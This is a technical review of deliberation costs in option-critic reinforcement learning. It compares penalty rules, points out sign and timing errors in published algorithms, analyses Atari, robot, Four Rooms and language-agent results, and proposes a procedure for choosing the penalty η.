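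The middle case follows an argument by Harb and colleagues. An agent that expects to stop in the next cell anyway gains little by holding a poor option for one more step. Waiting postpones the penalty by a step, which saves only (1 − γ)η, or 0.0002, but wastes two moves worth 0.017.

The gap grows with η. Suppose the running option moves away from the goal in every cell, and its replacement would go straight there without stopping. With accurate values, the full-cost rule favours stopping at once for any η smaller than V, but the margin-only rule does not. Under the margin-only rule, if β is the same in all these cells, it settles where the shortfall equals η. Where the value is near 0.85, β is about 0.84 for η = 0.02 but only 0.15 for η = 0.1, which keeps the wrong option running for between six and seven steps on average.

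In the last row of the table, however, the full-cost rule keeps the agent in its current option longer. Switching now would mean three stops in total, so the agent accepts a delay of about six moves to avoid them. That is the better decision if each stop really costs 0.02, but it is over-commitment if η is only a device for lengthening options. Counting future costs can also make an agent stop sooner, as Bacon notes, because stopping once now may let it choose an option that avoids several later stops.

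The full-cost rule does put a ceiling on the damage. Let Q* and D* be the return and deliberation of the best behaviour on the task, and let Q and D belong to the best solution of the penalised problem. Since that solution has the higher penalised score,

Q* − Q ≤ η(D* − D) ≤ ηD*.

The penalty can therefore reduce task reward by at most the total penalty that the best behaviour would incur. For the corner walk with one stop, this bound is about 0.019, or two moves. The bound assumes that training finds the best solution, which gradient methods do not guarantee. No similar bound follows for the margin-only rule, because its update does not come from a single objective of this kind.

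### Errors in the printed algorithms

Harb and colleagues' algorithm trains several copies of the agent in parallel. It stores the current cost in a variable c and adds c to the reward. In the preprint, the loop sets c to 0 at the start and whenever an option continues, but never gives it another value. An implementation of that loop therefore adds no cost to the reward. Only the "+ η" in the termination update has any effect, so the program follows the margin-only rule even if its user wants λ = γ.

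The published version sets c to η after a stop but adds c to the reward, which would encourage stopping. The equations in the same paper subtract the cost. Bacon's thesis is also inconsistent, describing a subtraction in the text but giving the formula as R + η. The error is probably only in the printed formulas, since options in the experiments became longer as η rose, but a designer should not copy the sign.

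The timing also needs correcting, because the published loop calculates the modified reward before it checks whether the option stops. If c carries over to the next pass, the cost is subtracted from the first reward of the newly chosen option instead of the last reward of the option that stopped. That lowers the new option's value in this cell and can lower V too. The termination update then adds η to an advantage that may already reflect the charge, so the effective margin can approach 2η. Harb and colleagues give the correct instruction in their earlier paper, which is to subtract the cost from the last reward.

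The published algorithm avoids an error in the preprint. The preprint's termination update uses the state in which the agent took its action, while the theorem requires the state it reaches next. After a stop, the current option in the earlier state may be one that the agent has just picked, usually because it looked best. The update would then keep evaluating new choices instead of the option that should have ended.

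Both versions also start the calculation of each return from V, even if the loop ends while an option is still running. In that case, they should start from Q, the value of the running option. V is usually higher than Q, so a poor option that is still running looks better than it is.

A last discrepancy is harmless. Subtracting η on arrival, instead of γη, produces a margin of η/γ, which is 0.0202 when η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99. Ammoura and colleagues make the convention explicit. Their method learns a cost for each state and option, and setting that cost to γη everywhere recovers the fixed margin.

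### Why β moves towards 0 or 1

Even a moderate penalty generally makes the best stopping probability 0 or 1. With the values held fixed, the value on arrival is linear in β, so it is highest at one end of the range. The best β is 0 if the shortfall is less than η and 1 if it is greater. All values of β are equally good only when the shortfall is exactly η.

With η = 0.02, an option that is 0.019 worse than the alternative should never stop in that cell, and one that is 0.021 worse should always stop, though the difference between them is only about a quarter of a move. Increasing η moves the boundary between cells where the option always continues and cells where it always stops, rather than making every option a little longer. The length of the option depends on how soon the agent crosses that boundary.

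For the full-cost rule, this holds even when the values change with β. If the policy over options and the sub-policies stay fixed, stopping is an ordinary choice in a Markov decision process, so at least one optimal solution has every β at 0 or 1. The margin-only rule allows exceptions, such as the option that moves away from the goal. That option's shortfall depends on how long it will continue, so lower values of β in later cells make stopping now more attractive.

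Training moves β toward 0 or 1 slowly because the sigmoid flattens out there. With the step size from the earlier examples and A + η fixed at +0.01, β takes about 5,300 visits to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and about 43,000 to reach 0.01. The same flatness delays any reversal. If the task changed so that the option was 0.05 worse than the alternative, with η still at 0.02, β would take about 1,800 visits to return to 0.5 from 0.1, but about 14,400 from 0.01. Long training with a margin can therefore make an option harder to dislodge even if η never changes.

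These figures assume a separate weight for each cell, but shared weights let one cell affect another. Bacon tested this in Four Rooms by giving each termination function a bias term, a single number that contributes to β in every cell. Without a margin, the options ended up stopping almost immediately, which had not happened in his version with no bias term, probably because the small upward pushes from all the cells accumulated in the shared number. Using the margin-only rule and raising η in small steps to 0.015 brought β down. At large values of η, the agent also tended to use fewer of its options, because each one stopped less often.

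A neural network shares most of its weights across states, so a designer cannot assume that a margin will lengthen an option only in states where continuing is nearly harmless.

### Whether η represents a real cost

Harb and colleagues justify the penalty through bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's account of decision-makers with limited time and computation. They assume that choosing an option takes effort, such as transferring data to and from a graphics processor, while running it takes no extra effort or a constant amount per step. They compare this to theories of the brain in which slow planning selects a habit that then runs quickly.

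Bacon and Precup give the example of a charging rhinoceros, which leaves no time to work out the best response.

Longer options spread the cost of a choice over more steps. Let κ be the probability of continuing, the same in every state. The expected discounted duration is

1 + γκ + (γκ)² + … = 1/(1 − γκ),

so the average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. For γ = 0.99, κ = 0.9 and η = 0.02, the duration is about 9.2 and the cost is about 0.0022 per step. An option that stops after every step costs 0.02 per step, roughly nine times as much.

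| Continuation probability κ | Mean steps | Discounted duration | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0101 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.0022 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16.8 | 0.0012 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 0.0004 |

Strictly, the formula applies to a cost charged when an option starts. Charging it when the option stops, as in the derivation above, gives γ(1 − κ)η, or 0.00198 instead of 0.00218 in the example. Either way, lengthening options from one step to ten lowers the cost by about 0.018 per step, while going from ten to twenty lowers it by only another 0.001. So the argument supports avoiding one-step options much more strongly than it supports using very long ones.

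It also depends on choosing an option taking more computation than continuing one, and in the Atari agents the difference was tiny. One network processed the screen and supplied the sub-policies, the termination functions and the option values. The agent needed most of that computation at every step, because it had to select an action and sample whether to stop even when the option continued. Based on the layer sizes in Bacon's thesis, the shared part of the network takes about 9.3 million multiplications per input. Scoring eight options adds 4,096, or less than 0.05 per cent.

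Harb and colleagues tried values of η from 0 to 0.03, a range they chose to suit the general scale of the values in the games rather than by measuring computation. They noted that games with frequent high rewards would need a larger penalty, although higher rewards don't require more computation. In the earlier paper, they also raised the penalty gradually during training, whereas a real computational cost would have been present from the start. They did this because starting with a high penalty had made options last for whole episodes.

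They also suggest that η corrects for errors or uncertainty in the value estimates. This interpretation fits the noise example better, because a margin larger than the average spurious shortfall stops noise from raising β. But it would justify basing η on the size of the errors and reducing it as the critic improves, whereas a fixed deliberation cost would not. In these experiments, η is best understood as a tuning parameter. Bacon and Precup concede that reinforcement learning still lacked test environments that suitably reflected limits on time and computation.

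When deliberation has a real cost, a designer can measure it but still has to convert it into reward. Suppose each choice takes as long as two moves, and the environment waits. The delay multiplies the value of everything that follows by γ², so the cost is V(1 − γ²). That is about 0.017 where V is 0.85 and half as much where V is 0.425. A constant η is therefore only an approximation, even for a delay of fixed length.

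Some costs arise only when the option changes, such as loading a different set of experts into memory. Harb and colleagues mention communication as another benefit of long options, since an agent can send the name of an option instead of all its details, and it need not repeat the name if it picks the same option again. Their general formula allows for this because the cost may depend on the next option as well as the current one. Charging η only for a switch changes the margin from η to

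η(1 − μ(o|s′)),

where μ(o|s′) is the probability of picking the same option again. In the earlier example, the policy over options picked the better option 95% of the time. With η = 0.02, the better option would get a margin of only 0.001 and the worse one a margin of 0.019. The better option gets almost no protection from stopping, but that does little harm here, because the agent usually picks it again without paying.

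The full-cost rule is the natural choice for a measured cost, because the agent will also incur the later costs and should plan for them. If η only serves to prevent collapse, the margin-only rule has the advantage of keeping the critic's estimates in units of task reward. The designer then needs to check for options that keep moving the wrong way while their shortfall stays close to the margin.

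## Setting the size of the penalty

The deliberation cost η is measured in units of reward, but its derivation doesn't determine its value. Designers have mostly tried a few values and kept one that worked. Bacon and colleagues used a margin of 0.01 in all four of their Atari games and reported no other value. Harb and colleagues ran the first real sweep, and their results are less clear-cut than the idea behind the deliberation cost would suggest.

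### The Atari sweep

Harb and colleagues trained their asynchronous advantage option-critic agent on Amidar, Asterix, Breakout and Hero, for up to 80 million frames per game. Usually sixteen copies of the agent played in parallel and pooled their updates. The agent received the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale, and repeated each action four times. The learning rate was the same throughout. Harb and colleagues tried three penalties under the margin-only rule (λ = 0), which leaves out the cost of later stops, and six under the full-cost rule (λ = γ), which includes it.

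In each cell below, the first number is the score from the 2017 preprint and the second is the published version's average over five runs.

| Rule | η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 0 | 512 / 503 | 1,950 / 7,543 | 395 / 366 | 2,625 / 12,254 |
| Margin-only | 0.010 | 535 / 830 | 4,700 / 6,170 | 421 / 399 | 19,805 / 25,310 |
| Margin-only | 0.020 | 880 / 799 | 5,400 / 7,799 | 430 / 390 | 20,100 / 22,692 |
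| Margin-only | 0.030 | 854 / 808 | 3,000 / 4,986 | 363 / 382 | 13,490 / 20,766 |
| Full-cost | 0.005 | 323 / 776 | 3,200 / 5,327 | 407 / 386 | 0 / 10,753 |
| Full-cost | 0.010 | 421 / 809 | 700 / 6,851 | 182 / 396 | 13,835 / 26,911 |
| Full-cost | 0.015 | 650 / 810 | 3,500 / 5,830 | 416 / 373 | 14,275 / 24,737 |
| Full-cost | 0.020 | 285 / 742 | 6,800 / 6,335 | 383 / 384 | 13,970 / 28,844 |
| Full-cost | 0.025 | 777 / 780 | 8,700 / 4,798 | 414 / 378 | 13,630 / 24,974 |
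| Full-cost | 0.030 | 567 / 765 | 2,450 / 4,840 | 392 / 377 | 19,745 / 19,849 |

Judging by the preprint alone, the penalty appears to work very well. With the margin-only rule and η = 0.02, the agent beat its unpenalised counterpart in all four games, and its Hero score rose from 2,625 to 20,100. But the scores vary erratically with η, and it is hard to see why such small changes would matter so much. Under the full-cost rule, the Asterix score fell from 8,700 at η = 0.025 to 2,450 at 0.030, and the Hero score rose from 0 at 0.005 to 13,835 at 0.010.

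The preprint gives neither the number of runs nor any measure of spread. All forty of its option-critic scores are whole numbers, and every Asterix score is a multiple of 50. Averages over several games would almost never fit this pattern, so each score is probably from a single game, or is a median or maximum.

Most of the jumps disappear in the five-run averages. The drop in Asterix between 0.025 and 0.030 becomes a tiny rise, and the setting that gave the preprint's best Asterix score has the worst average of the ten. The unpenalised agent's Asterix score nearly quadruples. Chance may not explain all of these changes, since the two printed algorithms differ and the code may also have changed.

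Judged by the averages, the effect of the penalty varied by game. In Amidar, all nine penalised settings beat the unpenalised agent, by 47% to 65%. In Hero, eight of the nine did, by 62% to 135%, while the smallest penalty did slightly worse than none. The gains in Breakout were only 2% to 9%. In Asterix, only one setting beat the unpenalised agent, by 3%, and the other eight did 9% to 36% worse.

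The published table gives no spread, so differences of a few per cent mean little. The gains in Amidar and Hero appear at nearly every η, which is decent evidence for using some penalty in those two games. But it also makes the sweep weak evidence for any particular value. In Amidar, anything from 0.005 to 0.03 worked about equally well.

The table also can't show whether options were worth having. It includes published scores for A3C, the agent without options on which Harb and colleagues built theirs, but those scores come from games that started from positions in human play, while the option agents started from random ones. A3C's 552 in Breakout is higher than any option agent's score in either version, but the scores are not directly comparable.

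### Longer, better or easier to read

Three claims about the penalty are easy to confuse: that it lengthens options, that it raises the score, and that it makes the agent's behaviour easier to interpret.

The best-supported effect of the deliberation cost is that options last longer. Without a cost, the agent's stop rate soon climbed to 100%. Raising η quickly brought it down, though by different amounts in different games, but did not reliably raise scores, as the Asterix results show. In Liu and Jing's always-stop control, agents kept the whole benefit of extra options even though no option lasted more than one step, so that benefit did not depend on longer options.

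The argument that a deliberation cost makes options easier to interpret is based on images from Amidar, a game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and tries to cover as much of it as possible while avoiding enemies. Harb and colleagues coloured the agent's path by the option running at each point. Without a cost, the colours are jumbled because options stop at every step and turn up anywhere. Adding a cost makes one option run along a whole stretch of the path and stop only at certain intersections, where the policy over options can pick one that leads in another direction.

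The margin alone could produce this pattern. Along a corridor there is little to do except keep going, so several options may be worth about the same, and even a small margin prevents a stop. At an intersection the options may lead different ways, and the wrong one can fall short by more than η. The stops would then mark the places where the choice of option matters, which would help anyone follow what the agent is doing.

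But this is one game, and Harb and colleagues do not count how many stops fall at intersections or how many intersections the agent passes without stopping. An evaluator could count both over several seeds. Ammoura and colleagues say that although some options lasted longer in Four Rooms, their results there are not evidence that the options had specialised in meaningful ways.

### Simulated robots

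The follow-up, *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, moves from games to simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. It combines option-critic with proximal policy optimisation, a training method that limits how much one update can change the probabilities of the agent's actions. Each agent had two options and trained for a million steps, with 12 random seeds per task.

On most tasks, the agents with options and a deliberation cost learned faster and finished with higher scores than agents without options. The improvement did not grow in proportion to η. The paper attributes this to the scale of returns, which differs between tasks and changes during training, so the effect of a fixed η varies too. It suggests that the agent should learn η.

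The most striking result came from HopperIceBlock, a purpose-built task in which a one-legged robot has to get past slippery blocks by jumping over them or sliding across. A score of about 1,200 means the robot has learned to pass a block, and only the agent with options reached that score. It used one of its two options to hop when no block was near, and both to get past a block.

On the standard tasks, by contrast, one option built up momentum at the start of an episode and then never ran again, so the agent used only one other option for nearly the whole episode. The option agents still scored higher, which makes it doubtful that well-timed switching was the reason.

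The comparison does not isolate what the penalty contributed, because the baseline agents had no options. The option agents also differed from the baselines in having their rewards divided by ten, which made the termination updates smaller and more stable. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the margin as multiplying η by ten, so reusing this paper's η elsewhere requires checking the reward scale first.

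### Later tests

Nine years after the Atari sweep, Ammoura and colleagues reported length and return side by side. They compared their nearly collapsed Four Rooms agent with two agents with a fixed penalty, testing each on 100 episodes per seed. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds where it matters most.

| η | Steps to the goal | Discounted return | Stops | Switches | Mean duration |
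|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.56 ± 9.06 | 0.794 ± 0.053 | 17.11 | 7.41 | 1.46 ± 0.06 |
| 0.005 | 32.99 ± 20.55 | 0.777 ± 0.087 | 18.45 | 10.30 | 1.73 ± 0.18 |
| 0.010 | 30.23 ± 8.55 | 0.777 ± 0.050 | 11.47 | 5.15 | 2.33 ± 0.50 |

The options became longer, and the differences are large compared with the spread. At η = 0.01 they lasted 60% longer than without a penalty. Stops per step fell from 0.64 to 0.56 to 0.38 as the penalty increased. The number of stops per episode is a misleading measure of option length, because it rose at η = 0.005, where longer episodes gave more chances to stop.

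Return was 0.017 lower, equivalent to about two moves of delay, but returns vary too much for ten seeds to distinguish a difference that small from zero. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level would require about 145 seeds per setting. That is feasible on a grid, where Liu and Jing ran 350, but far more than anyone has run on Atari.

These options still lasted little more than two steps, so the test covers only mild penalties. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, write that the agent avoids switching even when it needs to if η is too high, and goes back to stopping options constantly if η is too low. Ammoura and colleagues say the same, but the values they used in Four Rooms are not high enough to show the agent avoiding necessary switches.

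*Flexible Option Learning* (Klissarov and Precup, 2021) also uses the symbol η, but for the probability that a training step updates every option that might have been running, instead of only the one that was. Its agent had no penalty on stopping. On two simulated robot tasks, the agent still used both of its options for several steps at a time, though some seeds and learning rates gave degenerate options. This suggests that the learning rate also affects whether options last, so a designer who sweeps the penalty at a single learning rate may blame it for a problem with another cause.

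### Why the same η can be strict or lax

Training compares η with a difference between two values. That difference depends on the rewards, the discount factor and how far away the reward is, so η is meaningful only relative to them.

Take Four Rooms with a discount factor of 0.99, moves that never fail, and a policy over options that always picks the best option. Let d be the distance to the cell next to the goal, so that the best option is worth V = 0.99ᵈ. An option that takes k extra moves is worth 0.99ᵈ⁺ᵏ. Under the margin-only rule, training favours keeping that option as long as

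0.99ᵈ (1 − 0.99ᵏ) < η.

The table gives the longest detour that satisfies this condition. Four Rooms is too small to have distances of 100 or more, but a larger maze with the same reward would have them.

| η | Extra moves tolerated at d = 10 | At d = 100 | At d = 200 | Distance from which even an option that never arrives passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 528 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 390 |
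| 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 136 | 230 |

An option that never reaches the goal is worth 0, so its shortfall is V. At a distance of 230 from the goal, V drops below 0.1, so a margin of 0.1 keeps the useless option running for as long as the agent stays at least that far away. The full-cost rule has the same limit when the replacement would need no further stops, because choosing again is then worth V − η, which is negative at those distances, while continuing is worth 0.

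For short detours there is a simple rule of thumb. One move of delay loses about (1 − γ)V, so η tolerates roughly

η / ((1 − γ)V)

extra moves. Where V is 0.9, a penalty of 0.02 allows about two moves with γ = 0.99 and about 22 with γ = 0.999. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted therefore makes it about ten times as tolerant of detours, unless η comes down as well.

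The size of the rewards matters just as much. In Pinball, Ammoura and colleagues gave their fixed-cost agent an η of 0.02. Reaching the goal there earns 10,000 points, and every step subtracts either 1 or 5, which is at least fifty times the penalty. Unless the code rescales the rewards, this agent had practically no penalty. To have the same ratio to the goal reward as 0.02 has in Four Rooms, η would need to be 200. The Pinball results are therefore poor evidence of how a fixed cost of sensible size would perform.

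Values also change as the agent learns. They often start close to zero, so every gap between option values is smaller than η, and training lowers β everywhere before the agent has found out which option is better.

When η stands for a real cost, the designer has to weigh that cost in deciding how long an option should last. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (2026) studies this choice for agents that plan with an approximate model of their environment. A long option saves deliberation, but small errors in the model compound while the option runs and make the plan worse. The paper derives the best stopping probability from the deliberation cost and the size of the error, both for a model learned from limited data and for an outside influence that the agent observes only when an option ends.

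As a toy example, suppose each choice of option has a deliberation cost of 0.02, and the nth step after it loses 0.0001 × n because the agent's information is out of date. The average loss per step for an option of n steps is then 0.02/n + 0.00005(n + 1), which is lowest at n = 20. If the deliberation cost quadruples to 0.08, the best length only doubles, to 40. An option-critic agent looks at the current state on every step, so it loses less from outdated information, but a deliberation cost four times as high still may not justify options four times as long.

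### A procedure for choosing η

No experiment described here tests a general recipe. The following one puts the results above in a workable order.

1. **Look for a real cost first.** If choosing an option takes measurable time or computation, convert that into reward and use the result as η. Tuning it for a better score would defeat the purpose. The remaining steps are for a penalty whose only job is to prevent collapse.

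2. **Measure the gaps between options.** Train an agent with β fixed at about 0.1 and record, in the states it visits, how far each option's value falls below the best one's. An agent with collapsed options is a bad source for these figures. Its options stop after one step, so the value of a bad option includes only one wrong move, which costs about 0.017 where V is 0.85. Ten steps in the wrong direction would cost about 0.15. Note as well how much each gap fluctuates late in training, when the values should have settled.

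3. **Start with fractions of the typical gap.** A tenth, a quarter and a half are reasonable guesses. For a median gap of 0.05, they give penalties of 0.005, 0.0125 and 0.025, which tolerate roughly half a move, one and a half moves and three moves where V is 0.85. The penalty also has to exceed the average shortfall that noise alone produces. If even the largest of the three does not, the critic needs work first, because a margin wide enough to hide the noise would hide many real differences too.

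4. **Run the sweep with a zero and an excessive value.** The zero shows whether the penalty does anything. A value above the median gap shows what over-commitment looks like on this task, so that the designer can recognise a milder case. Seeds and test conditions should match across settings, as in the always-stop control. A table of averages without their spread, like the one for Atari, can't settle which η is best.

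5. **Read duration and return together.** Return here means task reward, without the penalty subtracted. If options get longer and return holds steady, the smallest η that gives the desired length is the one to keep. If return falls, the penalty is too large or the task punishes long options. If return rises, it is worth checking that the gain appears at neighbouring values of η, since the best of nine noisy settings will usually look good by luck. Each option's share of the steps belongs in the same table.

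6. **Test far from the reward.** An η tuned on short routes tolerates much longer detours on long ones. Starting some test episodes as far away as the task allows will reveal this, and so will measuring the extra steps separately for near and far starts. The designer should repeat the whole procedure after any change to the reward scale or the discount factor.

Sometimes no constant η works at the sixth step. A value large enough to prevent needless stops near the goal may keep bad options running in states far from it, while a smaller value lets options collapse. The penalty then has to vary with the state.

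## Penalties that change with time or with value

Two methods replace the hand-set η with a formula. Leal and colleagues lower the penalty the longer the agent stays with an option. Ammoura and colleagues set it according to how far the running option's value exceeds that of the others. Neither method needs a sweep over η, but the first still contains a constant in units of reward, and the second does little to discourage switching when several options are about equally good.

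### A cost that falls while an option lasts

The flexible cost of Leal and colleagues is

η = 1/(1 + κ),

where κ is now a counter that grows while the agent stays with one option, not the continuation probability from earlier. The penalty is 1 when the agent has just picked an option, 0.5 when κ is 1, 0.1 when κ is 9 and 0.02 when κ is 49. Leal and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to get around a wall. With a falling cost, the robot stays on a detour long enough to try it and can then give it up cheaply.

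This is a margin-only rule because the penalty enters only the termination update, not the critic's target. A bad option gets the most protection right after the agent picks it and very little after a long run. This should discourage rapid switching without protecting options that are no longer useful, provided the starting penalty suits the task.

But the starting penalty is always 1, whatever the rewards are. In Four Rooms every value lies between 0 and 1, so a margin of 1 is as large as the largest possible gap between two options. Training therefore lowers β even for a useless option until κ has grown. If an option is 0.05 worse than the alternative, training stops lowering its β only when κ reaches 20, and the whole walk from the corner to the goal takes 14 moves. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns a point for every step it keeps a pole balanced, values can approach 100 with a discount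 factor of 0.99. The same starting penalty is then only about 1% of the value.

The termination function also can't adjust to the changing penalty within a cell, because β depends on the state and the option but not on κ. The updates average the margins from different visits. Over a run of 27 steps, the margin averages between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on whether the count starts at 1 or 0. This average is at least three times the largest fixed cost in the Atari sweep.

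### Errors in the printed algorithm

In the printed algorithm, κ changes only when an option stops. It goes up by one if the next option chosen is the same and resets to zero otherwise. The penalty falls as κ rises, so it falls fastest for collapsed options, such as one that stops in every cell and is always chosen again. An option that runs for fifty steps without stopping leaves the penalty unchanged.

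Even that count is wrong if a programmer follows the loop literally. At the end of every step, after any new choice, the loop copies the current option into the variable for the previous option, so the two are equal at the next stop, except possibly on the first step of an episode. κ therefore almost never resets and counts nearly all stops. After 99 of them the penalty has fallen to 0.01, no matter how often the agent has changed options.

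The termination update also has the wrong sign. It adds a term that both the paper's own gradient and the original algorithm by Bacon and colleagues subtract. With η = 1, equally good options and the step size from the earlier examples, the correct update lowers β from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 53 visits, while the printed one raises it to 0.9 just as quickly. The printed algorithm also makes this update after choosing a new option, so when an option ends, the update changes the new option's β instead of the old one's.

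The sign error is probably only in the paper and not in the code, since agents with the flexible cost changed option less often in the two tasks for which Leal and colleagues plot the frequency of changes. In a follow-up, *Flexible Deliberation Costs via Inversely Proportional Decay in the Option-Critic Architecture*, Leal, Melchiades and Ramos redefine κ as the number of consecutive steps in one option, which matches the original idea. Their gradient formula still lacks the minus sign.

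### Results of the flexible cost

Both papers use the same four tasks, with ten runs for each setting. Besides Cart Pole, the tasks are landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and making simulated robots walk (Ant and Half Cheetah). The first paper reports average rewards during training, and the follow-up reports average returns over the last 100 episodes.

| Task | First paper: no cost | First paper: flexible | Follow-up: no cost | Follow-up: fixed costs, averaged | Follow-up: flexible |
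|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 328.6 | 415.4 | 356.6 | 374.8 | 482.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 191.3 | 225.7 | 191.3 | 84.3 | 225.7 |
| Ant | 680.7 | 1,287.5 | 1,361.4 | 1,305.1 | 1,703.0 |
| Half Cheetah | 1,738.1 | 2,001.5 | 1,422.1 | 1,475.0 | 1,671.3 |

Agents with the flexible cost outperformed agents with no cost every time, by 15% to 89% in the first paper and by about 18% to 35% in the follow-up. Neither table shows how much results varied between runs. The first paper has no fixed-cost agent for comparison, so its gains might come from having any penalty at all rather than from making it flexible.

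The follow-up adds fixed costs to the comparison but reports only their average score, without listing the constants it tried or the score for each. A designer who had run a sweep would use the best constant. In Lunar Lander the fixed costs averaged less than half the score of the agent without a cost, so at least one constant must have cut the score by more than half. The comparison therefore shows that the flexible cost is safer than choosing η blindly, but not that it beats a well-chosen constant.

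Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The Lunar Lander scores are the same in both papers, but one describes them as averages during training and the other as averages over the last 100 episodes. In Half Cheetah, the follow-up trained for three times as many episodes, yet both agents scored over 300 points lower than in the first paper, a bigger change than the 249-point gap between the two agents. The Ant results are more plausible. With 7,000 training episodes instead of 4,000, the agent without a cost considerably narrowed the gap, which suggests that much of the original 89% gain came from learning sooner.

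The results in Four Rooms conflict. Leal and colleagues report that their agent recovered faster than plain option-critic when the goal moved, but in Ammoura and colleagues' test, the flexible-cost agent was by far the slowest to reach the goal. The step size may explain the difference. Ammoura and colleagues used 0.25 for the termination functions, while the follow-up by Leal and colleagues gives a learning rate of 0.003. If that rate applied to the termination functions, a margin of 1 would take about 4,400 visits instead of 53 to lower β from 0.5 to 0.1, so the excessive starting penalty would have had far less effect.

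Leal and colleagues warn that the agent could come to depend too much on a single option. They suggest smoothing the changes in κ, but this would leave the starting penalty at 1. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with a fraction of the typical gap between options would address the problem more directly, but the designer would again have to set a constant.

### Penalising changes that come too early or too late

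In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the agent is a language model that works towards a written subgoal, such as "heat the object". On each turn, it keeps or replaces the subgoal, then takes an action. The paper's method, STAC, penalises replacing a subgoal too early and keeping one too long, with limits of two and eight turns.

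STAC builds on HiPER, which trains the keep-or-replace decision by comparing the estimated returns from replanning and carrying on. HiPER rescales this signal in every batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. STAC then subtracts 0.1 for a decision that breaks either limit, so the penalty is always a tenth of a standard deviation, whether the task's reward is 1 point or 10,000. The relative size of the flexible cost, by contrast, changes with the reward scale. STAC also does not change the critic, so the critic's value estimates stay in units of the training reward.

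With the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, the best versions of the agent succeeded in 91.4% of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, compared with 83.3% for HiPER. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rates were 69.3% and 61.4%. The gains were larger with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where success rates rose from 28.6% to 52.1% in ALFWorld and from 1.8% to 17.6% in WebShop.

The timing of decisions also changed. By the end of training in ALFWorld, HiPER replaced a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of turns, and STAC did so on 7%. The share of turns on which the agent kept a subgoal too long also fell, from 15% with HiPER to 10% with STAC. It is encouraging that both fell, since a penalty on early changes alone could easily have made the agent keep subgoals too long.

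These results come from three seeds per setting. One HiPER seed ended training with only 1.6% of its outputs in a valid format, so some of STAC's advantage may come from preventing that breakdown. The limits are also based on a subgoal's age rather than its usefulness. A subgoal that needs ten actions incurs the late penalty while it is still the right one, but if a subgoal becomes pointless after three turns, the late penalty doesn't apply until much later.

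### A cost equal to the running option's lead

Ammoura and colleagues base the penalty on value instead of time. Their opportunity-cost option-critic aims for a cost of

y(s,o) = max{0, Q(s,o) − maxₒ′≠ₒ Q(s,o′)},

which is the running option's lead over its best rival, or zero if it has no lead. In the Four Rooms cell from the earlier examples, the option worth 0.853 has a cost of 0.053 when its only rival is worth 0.80. The option worth 0.80 has a cost of zero, and so would two options of equal value.

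The agent learns C(s,o), an approximation to this target, and applies it as a penalty when an option stops. The values include later penalties, as under the full-cost rule. The termination update uses C + γA in place of A. Suppose C is exact and the policy over options always picks the best option. If the running option is the best, A is zero and C equals its lead, so training lowers β. If another option is better, C is zero and A is negative, so training raises β.

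This fixes the original update's problem of moving β in only one direction. With a lead of 0.053, the best option's β now falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 1,000 visits, roughly as fast as the worse option's β rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The lead is a useful training signal, but it greatly overstates what the agent loses by stopping an option, because the policy over options usually picks the same one again. In the Four Rooms experiment, that policy chose at random among four options 1% of the time, so it would pick a different option about 0.75% of the time. If the other three options were each worth 0.053 less than the current one, stopping would lose about 0.0004 on average. The charge is more than 130 times as large.

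The cost also does not measure the effort of deciding. It is zero when four options are tied, although comparing them takes as much computation as it would if one had a clear lead. Harb and colleagues had earlier suggested basing the deliberation cost on "missed opportunity", but they had in mind environments that keep changing while the agent decides. Deliberating in such an environment causes a real loss, which the gap between two option values does not measure.

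#### Why the agent cannot learn the cost from return

It might seem simpler to train C like everything else, by maximising the return after costs. Ammoura and colleagues show why this fails. The quantity to maximise would be

task return − E[Σ γᵗ β C],

where the sum runs over all arrivals. With the sub-policies, termination functions and policy over options held fixed, C appears only in the part that the formula subtracts. Lowering C therefore improves the total wherever the option has some chance of stopping. If β is 0.5 and C is 0.05, for example, each arrival loses 0.025 on average, and setting C to zero removes the loss. The best solution is zero everywhere, which brings back plain option-critic. Longer options might eventually help the agent learn, but this gradient leaves out any such effect.

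So the agent trains C on a separate objective, the squared error ½(C − y)². It calculates the lead y from its current values, treats y as fixed, and moves C towards it. If C were stored in a table, with a step size of 0.25 and a constant lead of 0.05, it would go from 0 to 0.0125 on the first visit and reach about 0.047 after ten. This is ordinary regression, so a lower C is no longer better in itself.

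The agent has to calculate y at every step to train C, so it could use y directly. C smooths out fluctuations but lags when values change. Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that outdated costs may hold an option in place for a while after the environment changes. They also leave open whether the values and the cost settle down together, since the cost lowers the values of leading options, which narrows the leads from which the agent calculates the cost.

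The algorithm keeps the cost C from going negative by setting it to max(0, f), where f is the raw prediction. Wherever f is below zero, the gradient of C is zero, so a regression update in that state can't raise the cost. This should rarely matter in a table with small step sizes if f starts above zero. With shared weights, however, an update in one state can push f below zero in another, which sets the cost there to zero.

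### Close calls and noisy estimates

The target cost drops to zero as soon as another option seems better, even if the difference is only noise. If an option seems 0.005 worse, which is about half a move's delay in Four Rooms, a fixed margin of 0.01 still keeps training from raising its termination probability β. The opportunity cost gives that option no margin, so training raises β.

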